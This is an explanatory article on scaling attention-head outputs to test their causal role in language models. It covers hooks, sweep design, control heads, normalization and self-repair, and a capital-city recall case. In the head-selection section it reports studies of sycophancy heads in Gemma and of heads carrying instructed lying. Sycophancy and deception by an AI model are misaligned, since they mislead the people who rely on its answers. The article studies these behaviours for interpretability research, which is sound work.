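# Scaling attention-head outputs to test what a head contributes to a language model's behaviour

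## What an attention head adds to the model, and what scaling changes

Attention-head scaling tests what one small component of a language model contributes to the model's behaviour. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nearly all current models are transformers, a design in which components called attention heads carry information from one word to another. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for such experiments, has 144 heads, and Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model from Meta, has 1,024. To test one head, a researcher multiplies its output by a number below one while the model runs, leaves the other heads unchanged, and compares the answers with those of the unmodified model. If the behaviour shifts as the number falls, and does not shift when comparable heads are scaled the same way, the researcher has causal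 evidence that the behaviour depends on that head.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer turns each token (a word or fragment of a word) into a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which contains the heads, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses the name residual stream for this running sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

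Because the residual stream is a sum, an experimenter can shrink one term without changing the others from the same layer.

### How a head produces its output

Several heads work side by side in each layer. From the residual stream, a head computes a query vector for the current position, and a key vector and a value vector for each position up to and including the current one. The match between the query and a key gives that position's attention score. A function named the softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, which yields attention weights that are positive and sum to one. The head output $z_i$ at position $i$ is the average of the value vectors $v_j$ under these weights:

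$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $q$ and $k$ are the queries and keys, and $d$ is the length of each of these vectors, 64 in GPT-2 small. The layer then joins its twelve head outputs end to end into 768 numbers and multiplies them by a matrix, the output projection (o_proj in much model code), to get the vector that it adds to the residual stream. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one can cut that matrix into blocks, one for each head, and the same multiplication becomes a sum:

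$$y = \sum_h z_h W_h$$

$W_h$ is the slice of the output projection that belongs to head $h$. Some models also add a bias, a constant vector, at the end.

Papers use "head output" for different quantities. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term only for $z_h$, before the output projection, which is the sense that matters for scaling. Others use it for the product $z_h W_h$. Setting $z_h$ to zero makes both quantities zero, so the choice of definition doesn't affect an intervention. It can matter when measuring the size of a head's contribution, because the contributions of two heads may partly cancel once the output projection puts them in the same space.

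### The scaling factor and its equivalent forms

To scale head $k$, one multiplies its term by a factor α:

$$y(\alpha) = \alpha\, z_k W_k + \sum_{h \neq k} z_h W_h$$

With α = 1 the model is unchanged. Setting α = 0 ablates the head, which means removing its contribution to see what the model does without it. With α = 0.6 the layer adds 60 per cent of what the head would normally supply. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) apply a factor G between 0 and 1 at this point and describe the effect as a soft ablation. The layer's output changes linearly with α, but the model's answers may not, because later layers normalize the residual stream, transform it nonlinearly and sometimes compensate for the head's reduced contribution.

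The factor can sit in other places with the same result. If $A$ holds a head's attention weights and $V$ its value vectors, then

$$\alpha\,(AV)\,W_k = A\,(\alpha V)\,W_k = AV\,(\alpha W_k)$$

so halving the value vectors, halving the head output and halving the head's slice of the output projection are one operation. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, make a related observation: the projection that produces the values and the output projection are consecutive linear maps, which one could merge into a single matrix. A constant passes freely through such a chain.

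Scaling a head's value vectors is equivalent to scaling its outputs only if the same α applies at every token position. If a researcher scales only at the prompt tokens, scaling the value vectors weakens what the prompt supplies to every later position, including those of the answer. Scaling the outputs instead weakens what the head adds at the prompt positions, but the head still carries information from the prompt at full strength while the model generates its answer.

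Scaling value vectors to test one head also requires that the head have its own value vectors, and in many recent models it does not. *GQA* (2023) introduced grouped-query attention, which divides a layer's heads into groups. Each head keeps its own queries, but the heads in a group share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that two image-and-text models, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, have 28 query heads per layer but only 4 sets of keys and values. Halving one shared set of value vectors in these models therefore halves the outputs of seven heads at once. The head outputs remain separate because each head averages the shared values with its own attention weights, as the formulas in *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) show. When testing a single head, it is therefore safe to scale the head's output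 or its slice of the output projection.

### Operations that resemble scaling

Multiplying a head's attention scores before the softmax has a different effect from multiplying its output, though the two sound similar. Take a head whose scores for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0. The softmax turns these into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Halving the scores gives about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The weights still sum to one, but the head now draws more evenly on the three tokens. Even a factor of zero would not remove the head, which would then average all three tokens equally. Halving the head's output keeps the original mixture and makes the resulting vector half as long. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a language model with a built-in multiplier on every head output, explains that such a multiplier is equivalent to adding an empty token that absorbs part of the attention.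 At α = 0.5 the empty token takes half, and the real tokens keep their proportions. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) notes a limitation of multipliers applied after attention, which is that they give little control over the weight of individual tokens.

Some experiments change the attention scores directly. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) describes a method that rewrites them so that chosen tokens receive a set share of a head's attention, for instance 1 or 99 per cent. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a mask that lets certain GPT-2 heads attend from the verb to only one token, either the verb's true subject or a distracting noun. Both methods test whether it matters which tokens a head attends to, whereas scaling tests whether the model depends on that head's output.

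A steering vector is a direction that researchers compute from contrasting examples, such as positive and negative texts, and add to a model's internal vectors while it runs. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the method. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (Stoehr, Du and colleagues, 2024) compares steering with scaling. Steering replaces an internal vector $h$ with $h + \beta v$, which can change both its direction and its length. Scaling replaces it with $h(1 + \beta a)$, where $1 + \beta a$ corresponds to α, and can only lengthen, shorten or reverse $h$. For a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, at one point in each of its 48 layers, the scalar version fits 912 numbers and the vector version fits 1,459,200. On two synthetic tasks, the scalars did about as well at switching the model between a right and a wrong answer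 without disturbing other words. This shows that scaling can be enough to steer a simple choice, but Stoehr and colleagues scaled whole-layer outputs and the residual stream, not single heads, so it doesn't show how much any one head can do.

When adding a vector changes an answer, the change may come from information that the model would never have used on that prompt. Shrinking a head's output, by contrast, introduces no new direction at that point, although it slightly changes the direction of the residual stream as a whole because one term in the sum is smaller.

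Retraining adjusts many weights at once through optimization, which makes it hard to tell which adjustment produced which change in behaviour. Scaling involves no optimization once the researcher has chosen α, and switching it off restores the original model. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (2026) reports using head scaling because two forms of fine-tuning had failed to change a model's disposition without damaging the content of its answers.

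### Why intervene at all

Attention weights are easy to draw as a map from token to token, but two 2019 studies cast doubt on early researchers' common practice of treating these maps as explanations. Kadem and Zheng (2026) review both in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention patterns could produce identical predictions. Serrano and Smith found that removing the tokens with the highest weights often made little difference, while removing low-weight tokens sometimes ruined the prediction.

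Attention maps can mislead partly because they show a head's weights but not the size of the value vectors those weights multiply. Many heads place most of their weight on the first token of a text, whatever it is; Qiu and colleagues measured an average of 46.7 per cent across the layers of one ordinary model. If that token's value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing even though the map shows a strong pattern. To test how far the maps mislead, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues removed heads from 14 models during a multiple-choice knowledge test. When they chose heads by their attention to the first token, they could remove fewer than 5 per cent on average while keeping accuracy within 1 per cent of the original. They could remove more than 12 per cent when they used scores based on other properties, most often the size of the head output.

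An intervention holds the weights and prompts constant and varies only α, so any difference in the answers beyond sampling randomness comes from α. This is a narrow advantage over observation. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ranks the possible claims from weakest to strongest: correlation, decodability (one can recover a property from the activations), intervention effect, specific causal contribution, and mechanistic role. In Huang's experiment on GPT-2 small, ablating five selected heads one at a time lowered the log-probability of the right word in a copying task by 0.41 on average, against 0.03 for heads drawn at random. Ablating the selected heads affected copying more than arithmetic, but this gap was not clearly larger than the gap for random heads (p = 0.078), and the evidence for it was weaker still in a larger run (p = 0.274). The results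 therefore show an intervention effect but do not establish a specific causal contribution. Stoehr and colleagues caution more generally that an effective intervention at one place does not show that the behaviour resides there, since interventions elsewhere may work equally well.

### What partial scaling can add to removal

Ablation, the older test, sets a head's output to zero. Kadem and Zheng trace it to 2019 work by Michel and colleagues, who did this to each of the 144 heads in the language model BERT in turn and found that most contributed little. Ablation gives only one comparison per head, so it doesn't show how behaviour changes as the head weakens. If a model hedges in 40 per cent of its answers and removing a head lowers that to 10, the rate may have fallen evenly as the head weakened, which would suggest that the head supplies a graded signal. Or it may have stayed at 40 until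 the head was almost gone and then dropped as the text became incoherent. Only intermediate values of α can distinguish these cases.

Moderate values also keep the model closer to its normal working state, whereas an output of exactly zero, as Huang notes, never occurred in training. This matters most for long answers. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues warn that zeroing a single wrongly chosen head can spoil the rest of a generated text, because each bad token becomes part of the input for the next. However, gentler scaling has a smaller effect, which may be hard to distinguish from noise unless there are many prompts.

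### The implementation

Scaling a head takes a few lines of code. A hook is a function that runs whenever the model reaches a chosen component. A hook placed just before the output projection receives the joined head outputs, multiplies the target head's block of coordinates by α, and leaves the rest unchanged. In GPT-2 small, head 7 (counting from zero) occupies coordinates 448 to 511.

A hook that changes a head-sized block isolates one head only if it acts before the output projection, because afterwards every coordinate mixes contributions from all the heads. Huang found existing code that zeroed the block after the projection. Across the 144 heads, the effects it measured had almost no correlation with those from the correct version (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. The results were similar in DistilGPT2, a smaller model. The mistake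 causes no error message, so Huang's code includes tests that the hook alters only the intended block and that removing it restores the original output exactly. For scaling, a run at α = 1 should also reproduce the unmodified model's output.

The hook can apply the factor while the model processes the prompt, while it generates the answer one token at a time, or during both phases. Scaling at prompt tokens changes what later layers compute there, and the model uses those altered results throughout the answer. Scaling only at generated tokens leaves the processing of the prompt unchanged, including the step at its last token that selects the first word of the answer. A head that affects the answer only at that step would therefore look irrelevant.

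## How to sweep the factor and read the curve

A sweep runs the same prompts at several values of α and records every measure at each value. A convenient grid is 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, which starts with the unmodified model and ends with the head removed. Some experiments also use negative factors, which reverse the head's output. Whether the curve means anything depends mostly on how the researcher chose the heads and what they compared them with.

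### Choosing the heads

Since a model may have a thousand heads, researchers rank them first and sweep only a few. A head attribution is any score that ranks heads before the intervention. The easiest scores to compute come from observation, such as how much a head's attention changes when the behaviour appears, but they can lead researchers to choose the wrong heads.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. They gave Google's Gemma-2-9B-it 948 situations involving social pressure, each under a neutral persona and three agreeable ones (warm, flattering and conflict-avoiding). Of the 96 heads they examined, head 12 in layer 26 (L26H12) shifted its attention the most under all three agreeable personas, but removing it barely changed the model's outputs. The researchers conclude that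 the shift results from information already in the residual stream and that the head does not drive the sycophancy.

Removing two other heads, expected to be specific to the flattering and the conflict-avoiding persona, also had almost no effect. Setting either head's output to zero changed the next-token probabilities by less than 0.00025 in KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical. Conversely, L30H7 looked ordinary on all six attention measures, yet removing it disrupted the warm persona's output 2.34 times as much as the average for the other two. These tests covered one model and removed heads completely, and removing a single head can miss its contribution if other heads compensate. Still, a strong change in attention is not enough reason to call a head causal.

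Better attribution methods estimate what a head contributes to the answer. Direct logit attribution measures how much the head's output adds to the logit of the answer token, which is the score that the final softmax turns into a probability. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, use only the head's weights, without running the model. They compute which output tokens the head promotes for each input token, then count how often it maps, for example, a country to its capital. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, rank heads by replacing their outputs one at a time and measuring the change in the answer.

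Heads should be chosen on one set of prompts and swept on another, whatever score is used to choose them. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, chose their heads on 1,000 prompts and measured the effects on 2,000 new ones. Separate prompts are needed because the largest of many noisy estimates is usually inflated by chance. If none of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B had any effect, the highest estimate would still be expected to lie about 3.2 standard errors above zero, assuming independent, normally distributed errors. On new prompts, the expected estimate for that same head would be zero.

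### Running the sweep and its controls

Before running the sweep, the researcher should write down the measure and which way they expect it to move, for example that the share of hedged answers will fall as α falls. Otherwise they could count a curve in either direction as a success.

The next step is to run the model with the hook active at α = 1 and compare its log-probabilities with those of the untouched model. Comparing only the generated text can miss small numerical errors, because they often leave the chosen words unchanged. Multiplying a floating-point number by one leaves it exactly unchanged, so any discrepancy points to a fault in the hook or to a computation that varies between runs. Running the untouched model twice helps distinguish these causes, because only the second would make those two runs differ.

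The grid then runs on the fresh prompts with the same wording, decoding settings and maximum answer length throughout. If the model samples its answers, each value of α should start from the same random seed, and the whole sweep should run again with a second seed. Under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable token, the seed does not affect the answers, so the second seed is more useful for drawing another sample of prompts and another set of control heads.

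Control heads are heads that the researcher scales in the same way as the tested heads but does not expect to matter. They should match the tested heads in number, layer and output size. Layer matters because a head near the end of the model has few later components that could use its output or compensate for its loss. Size matters because shrinking a large vector disturbs the residual stream more than shrinking a small one, whatever the vector contains. It is best to measure size after the output projection, at the token positions where the head is scaled.

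Yang and colleagues instructed the model either to answer honestly or to lie, then copied average head outputs from the lying runs into the honest ones. Copying a handful of top-ranked heads reproduced most of the change in the answer, while copying the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. Random heads are easier to beat than a control whose output is the same size as the tested head's, because many heads add very little on any given prompt and a tested head can have a larger effect merely by being active.

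An unrelated task shows whether the intervention damages the model in general. After finding heads for particular relations, Elhelo and Geva set their outputs to zero and measured accuracy on the relation itself and on control tasks. They also removed random heads. Four of their results for one model show how much the outcome can vary:

| Relation | Unmodified | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed | Control tasks, before → after removing relation heads |
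|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89% → 90% |
| Country to language | 100% | 8% | 96% | 89% → 89% |
| Word to first letter | 91% | 34% | 87% | 91% → 74% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92% → 63% |

The result for capitals is about as clean as such experiments get. For comparatives, the relation heads clearly matter more than random heads, but the control tasks also lost 29 percentage points. Some of the fall from 91 to 20 per cent may therefore come from damage to abilities that many tasks share.

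### Why the effect is not proportional to α

Halving a head's output does not usually halve its effect. One cause is normalization: before each layer and again before computing the logits, most current models divide the residual stream by a measure of its own size. In root-mean-square normalization, which Llama models use, that measure is the square root of the average squared coordinate. Leaving out a learned multiplier for each coordinate,

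$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sigma(x)}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2}$$

where $d$ is now the number of coordinates in the stream. Suppose that there are only two, that the head writes (0, 3), and that everything else in the stream adds up to (4, 0). At α = 1 the stream is (4, 3) and σ is 3.54, so the normalized stream is (1.13, 0.85). At α = 0.5 the stream is (4, 1.5), σ falls to 3.02, and the result is (1.32, 0.50). The head keeps about 59 per cent of its normalized signal instead of 50. The other coordinate rises from 1.13 to 1.32, although the intervention never touched it.

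| α | Head's coordinate | Share of its value at α = 1 | Other coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 100% | 1.13 |
| 0.75 | 0.69 | 82% | 1.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 59% | 1.32 |
| 0.25 | 0.26 | 31% | 1.39 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0% | 1.41 |

In a real model one head makes up a much smaller part of the stream, but even a small change in the divisor can matter because it rescales every logit. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derived the effect for a head whose output goes straight to the final normalization:

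$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta \mathrm{DE}$$

$S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the intervention, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, which is the amount the head itself adds to the logit. For example, the correct token might have a logit of 15, with 0.3 of that coming from the head. If removing the head shrinks the divisor so that $S/S'$ is 1.02, the smaller divisor adds 0.3 to the logit and the loss of the head subtracts 0.306, so the logit falls by only 0.006.

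Rushing and Nanda found that the divisor usually shrinks. They studied one head in Pythia-160M, a small research model, on the tokens where the head contributed most. Setting the head's output to zero reduced the divisor on all of these tokens, replacing it with its average did so on 98.75 per cent, and replacing it with the output from unrelated text did so on 90.66 per cent. For another head in the last layer, zeroing sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been adding to it. Across several models, normalization made up for roughly 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda offer this figure only as a rough indication.

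To separate this effect from the rest, a researcher can freeze the normalization by reusing the divisors from the run at α = 1. In the two-coordinate example, the head's signal then falls by exactly half, to 0.42, and the other coordinate stays at 1.13. A frozen sweep can only supplement the ordinary one, because people don't use the model with its normalization frozen.

### Self-repair

Later components may also compensate for a weakened head, an effect called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured it in a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. For each attention layer, they compared its direct contribution to the logit of the model's preferred token with the drop in that logit when they replaced the layer's output. Without self-repair, the drop should be at least as large as the direct contribution, because later layers also lose some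 of their input. For most layers it was smaller. A later attention layer often increased its contribution, and late MLPs that normally lower the preferred token's logit lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these responses made up for about 70 per cent of the lost contribution.

McGrath and colleagues replaced whole layers, and Rushing and Nanda then showed that self-repair occurs when a single head is removed, on ordinary text and in several families of models. If a head adds 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the repair is 0.3. They found that the repair was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. On some tokens it exceeded the head's contribution, so the model did better without the head.

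Gupta and colleagues later split the repair into its parts. Their task presents sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, and the model should continue with "Mary". Retrieval heads raise the logit of the right name. Copy-suppression heads, later in the network, lower the logit of a name that the model is about to produce. The measure is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one, and the loss at the output satisfies

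$$H = D - R - B - N$$

Here $D$ is what the damaged heads no longer contribute, $R$ is the relief from weaker suppression, $B$ is the change in all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalization. With ten retrieval heads set to zero in GPT-2 XL, the repair was 0.97 logits, including 0.51 from $B$ and 0.32 from $R$.

The rest of the network compensated for removed heads much more in a small model than in a large one. Gupta and colleagues compared models from the Pythia family, which share the same training data, at the point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits. In the 410-million-parameter model, the rest of the network restored about 0.55 logits, leaving the right name slightly further ahead than before. In the 12-billion-parameter model, it restored only about 0.12, leaving a loss of about 0.38. A flat curve in a small model is therefore weak evidence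 that a head is irrelevant. The researchers saw the same trend with size in a second family of models, but it is uncertain how far this extends beyond name retrieval.

Repair also occurs after partial damage, the case that matters most for a sweep. In Pythia-410M, Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads to 4-bit precision, using deliberately poor settings. The heads stayed active but contributed 1.70 logits less, while the output fell by only 0.54 logits.

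How repair bends the curve depends on whether it grows in proportion to the damage. If the network always restores a fraction $r$ of what the head loses, the change at the output is

$$\Delta m(\alpha) = -(1 - r)(1 - \alpha)D$$

This is still a straight line in α, but shallower. It is flat at $r = 1$ and slopes slightly in the opposite direction at $r = 1.1$, the ratio implied by the 410-million-parameter result. A backup that starts working only below some level of α would instead bend the curve.

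Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that repair is proportional. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two MLP neurons that carried more than half of the model's true-or-false verdict on simple statements. They varied the neurons' signal in steps, or doses, and measured the contributions of 81 later components. The contribution changed with the signal in 68 of them, and 52 of those opposed the verdict less as the signal weakened. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at two others with an out-of-sample R² of 0.65 to 0.91 across the models. In GPT-2 small, seven of ten attention heads behaved the same way.

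On this account, other components were already counteracting the component before it was removed, and their effect fades with its signal, so nothing new switches on. Rushing and Nanda had thought a single mechanism unlikely. The newer evidence from Ahmad and colleagues is strong for the components they tested, but these were mostly neurons and directions chosen because their weights promote or suppress words about truth. They also note that their test can't rule out other smooth curves. The response flattened beyond the range of values that occur naturally, so the line can't be extended to every intervention that removes a head.

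Sweeping one head at a time can also miss a head's contribution when other heads can do the same job. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small, which take over when three primary heads fail. When heads were ranked by the effect of removing each one alone, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The paper reports that this rose to 94 per cent when the primary heads were removed first. Jain and colleagues also saw redundancy in Gemma, where removing L22H10 and L22H11 together caused less than a quarter as much disruption as the sum of their separate effects. If a head's curve is flat but its attribution score is high, it makes sense to sweep several candidate heads together and compare the result with a sweep of an equally large control group.

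### Recording log-probabilities beside the answers

A model's answer can stay the same while becoming less strongly preferred. For example, the logit of "yes" might exceed that of "no" by 2.0, 1.5, 1.1, 0.6 and 0.2 at the five values of α. Greedy decoding returns "yes" every time, but if these are the only two options, the probability of "yes" drops from 88 to 55 per cent. Another prompt might start with a lead of 0.1 and flip at the first step, although the head contributes much less to it. A curve of final answers therefore depends on how close each prompt was to flipping, as well as on the head's contribution.

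*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the problem. Its researchers found sets of heads that produced a target output when removed together, then pruned each set for as long as the target's probability stayed above 0.5. Leaving a single head out of its pruned set undid the effect for 4,484 of the 4,600 heads. Pruning had left most sets barely above the threshold, so this result is not good evidence that nearly every head was essential. The paper cautions that such yes-or-no outcomes indicate where heads act, not how much each contributes.

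For short answers, the log-probability difference between the right and wrong token is enough. Long answers are harder to compare because after the first changed word, the model is continuing a different text. One remedy is to write two fixed answers in advance, such as a plain and a hedged version of the same claim, and record the log-probability of both at every α. This shows gradual shifts that may not appear in the generated text. The generated answers still need scoring, since a change in log-probability that never alters an answer may have little practical importance.

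### Shrinking towards zero or towards the average

Multiplying a head output $h$ by α shrinks it towards zero. An alternative is to shrink it towards the head's average output μ over a set of prompts:

$$h(\alpha) = \mu + \alpha\,(h - \mu)$$

At α = 1 this gives the original output, apart from possible rounding error, and at α = 0 every prompt receives the same vector. Kadem and Zheng explain that replacing a head's output with its average lowers the risk of creating internal states that never arise in normal operation.

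Shrinking a head's output towards zero tests whether the model depends on that output at all, including any part that is the same on every prompt. Shrinking it towards its average keeps the constant part and tests whether the model depends on what varies between prompts. A head that recalls facts should show an effect in both sweeps. A head that pushes every answer equally towards hedging would show an effect only in the sweep towards zero, because its average contains the push. A head may therefore still affect how the model expresses itself even if the sweep towards the average has no effect.

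The scale that Ahmad and colleagues use makes it possible to compare the two. They pair each prompt with a counterpart of the opposite class, such as a true statement with a false version of it. If an activation is $a$ on the prompt and $a'$ on the counterpart, with midpoint $m$, then setting it to a value $v$ corresponds to a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

The dose is 1 for the normal value, 0 at the midpoint, where the activation no longer distinguishes the classes, and −1 when it takes the counterpart's value. Suppose that $a$ is 5 and $a'$ is 3:

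| α | Value when shrinking towards zero | Dose λ | Value when shrinking towards the average (4) | Dose λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 3.75 | −0.25 | 4.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | −1.50 | 4.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | −2.75 | 4.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.00 | −4.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The first step towards zero takes the activation past the midpoint, and the other three steps take it outside the range that either prompt produces. Most of the curve would then show how the model behaves under abnormal conditions. If the head's values on the two classes were 1 and −1, the midpoint would be zero and the two sweeps would coincide. A head output has many coordinates, so no single λ describes it fully, but comparing the size of the average with the variation around it still helps in choosing a grid. If the average is much larger, a finer grid near α = 1 will be more informative.

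The average also depends on the prompts used to compute it. An average over the test questions retains whatever they have in common, such as their format, while an average over general text does not. Researchers can also use an average from a contrasting condition, as Yang and colleagues did with their lying prompts, which tests whether the head carries the difference between the two conditions. The prompts used for the average should be separate from those in the final test.

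Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalization, because zeroing disturbs the size of the residual stream the most. This is good advice for measuring what a head computes from a particular prompt. But if the claim is that turning the head down changes the model's manner, zero is the relevant endpoint, and the average-based sweep is a check.

### Testing for a monotone response

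A response is monotone if the measure moves in one direction only as α falls. The plot of averages is a poor place to judge this, because prompts usually differ from one another far more than a head changes any of them. It is better to subtract each prompt's own result at α = 1 from its results at the other values. If $m_i(\alpha)$ is the measure on prompt $i$, the paired difference is

$$d_i(\alpha) = m_i(\alpha) - m_i(1)$$

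and the curve to plot is its average over prompts.

A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in the curve. The researcher draws prompts from the original set with replacement, as many as the set contains, and recomputes the curve. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the recomputed values at each α form an interval. Each draw must keep all five results for a prompt together, since they are not independent. The same draws give intervals for the change in the curve over each of the four steps between neighbouring values of α, from 1 to 0.75, from 0.75 to 0.5 and so on. These intervals are better for judging whether the curve is monotonic than those around the points, because a curve can lie well below its starting value at every later α and still turn upwards at the end.

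Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the order of the results matches the order of the α values, and is 1 if the measure falls every time α is lowered. With five values and no ties, swapping two neighbours lowers it to 0.9. If the factor has no effect and every order of the five results is equally likely, they appear in the predicted order once in 5! = 120 times. Three results do so once in 3! = 6, so the order alone is weak evidence in a sweep at 1, 0.5 and 0. Allowing either direction doubles these chances. Testing many heads also makes a chance match more likely. Among 20 independent heads with no effect, the probability that at least one gives the predicted five-point order is about 15 per cent.

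A stronger version uses the order within every prompt. The researcher computes the rank correlation for each prompt and averages the results. They then shuffle the α labels separately within each prompt and recompute the average, repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose average reaches the observed value.

For a fixed text, log-probabilities are a smooth function of α, and scaling almost any active head makes them rise or fall a little. Smooth curves are often monotone over a short range, so the five results are not exchangeable even for a head of no interest, and the odds of one in 120 no longer apply. Control heads provide a more realistic baseline. If the tested set were just another control set, it would have a 1 in 100 chance of producing a larger drop in the predicted direction than all of 99 matched control sets. Where layers are too small to supply that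 many matches, the researcher can also use heads from neighbouring layers.

To test the shape of the curve as well as its direction, one can follow Ahmad and colleagues and fit a line to the results at α = 1, 0.5 and 0, then check how well it predicts the results at 0.75 and 0.25. If it predicts them poorly, the head may still have a causal effect, but equal changes in α don't produce equal changes in the model's behaviour.

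### When the shape of the curve misleads

A head can affect the answer without producing a monotone curve. Suppose it adds 2 logits to the right token, and a backup head adds 1.5 once α drops below 0.5. The totals along the grid are 2, 1.5, 1, 2 and 1.5. The head affects the total at every step, but the rank correlation is close to zero. A head that supports the right answer directly but also feeds a component that suppresses that answer can also raise the logit over one part of the range and lower it over another. To test for such effects, the researcher can hold the later components at their outputs from the unmodified run and repeat the sweep. If the curve straightens, the response of those components caused the bend. Gupta and colleagues used this kind of test to measure how much selected backup heads affected the final prediction, with heads that had responded little as a control.

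If weakening a head raises the measure on half the prompts and lowers it on the rest, the mean curve may be flat even though the head affects every prompt. The paired differences reveal these opposite effects, and may show that the head does something different in each group. Dividing the prompts after seeing the results risks overfitting, so the split needs to be confirmed on new prompts.

A clean monotone curve can also have an uninteresting cause. Accuracy tends to fall as almost any kind of damage increases, and a rise in expressed doubt may be over-hedging, where the model becomes more doubtful about right and wrong answers alike. Normalization can also produce a steady trend. In the two-coordinate example, weakening the head raised the other coordinate at every step. If the same happens across a real residual stream, the gaps between logits widen and the model becomes more confident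 as α falls, even when the head carries no information specific to confidence. Scaling down control heads of similar output size should then produce a similar rise in confidence, and freezing the normalization should remove most of it.

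## One head and the capital of Poland: memory against context

*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) was an early demonstration of head scaling, on models that are small by current standards. The researchers gave a model a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked it for the capital of Poland. The model could copy London from the prompt (the in-context answer) or give Warsaw, which it had learned in training (the memorized answer). Scaling one of the model's 384 heads raised the share of in-context answers from 26 to 86.2 per cent, so a single head can control which of the two cities the model names. But the best scaling factor was negative, which reverses the head's output instead of removing it, so the result doesn't show what the model would do without the head.

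### The task and the models

The dataset contains 248 countries with their capitals, plus six aliases. Yu and colleagues paired each country with the capitals of the others, which gave 62,992 prompts, and let the model write a full sentence in reply to each. A reply that contained the city from the prompt counted as in-context, and one that contained the true capital counted as memorized.

They ran the prompts through six Pythia models, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and four sizes of GPT-2. Pythia's training text is public, so they could count how often each country and city appears in it. The models gave the memorized capital more often for countries that appear frequently, and copied the prompt's city less often when that city was common, such as Beijing. As the models got larger, they gave more memorized answers, first for the most frequent countries and then for rarer ones.

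The experiments on individual heads covered Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-2.8B and GPT-2 XL. The fullest results are for Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers of 16 heads.

### Projecting a head's output onto two cities

To find heads worth scaling, Yu and colleagues measured how far each one pushes the model towards Warsaw or London. The calculation has four steps:

1. Multiply the head output $z_h$ by $W_h$, the head's slice of the output projection, to get the vector that the head adds to the residual stream.
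2. Take the dot product of that vector with the vector for "Warsaw" in the unembedding matrix, which converts the residual stream into a logit for every token. Leaving aside the final normalization, this is what the head adds to the logit of "Warsaw".
3. Do the same for "London".
4. Subtract one result from the other.

With $u$ for the unembedding vectors, the score is

$$d_h = (z_h W_h)\cdot(u_{\text{Warsaw}} - u_{\text{London}})$$

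The score is positive if the head favours the memorized city and negative if it favours the city in the prompt. For example, a head that adds 3.0 to the logit of "Warsaw" and 0.5 to that of "London" has a score of 2.5.

The subtraction cancels whatever the head adds equally to both cities. A head that raised every capital equally would score zero, even if the model could not answer with a city without it. The score also measures only the head's direct effect on the output, so it misses any effect through later layers.

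### Choosing the head and the factor

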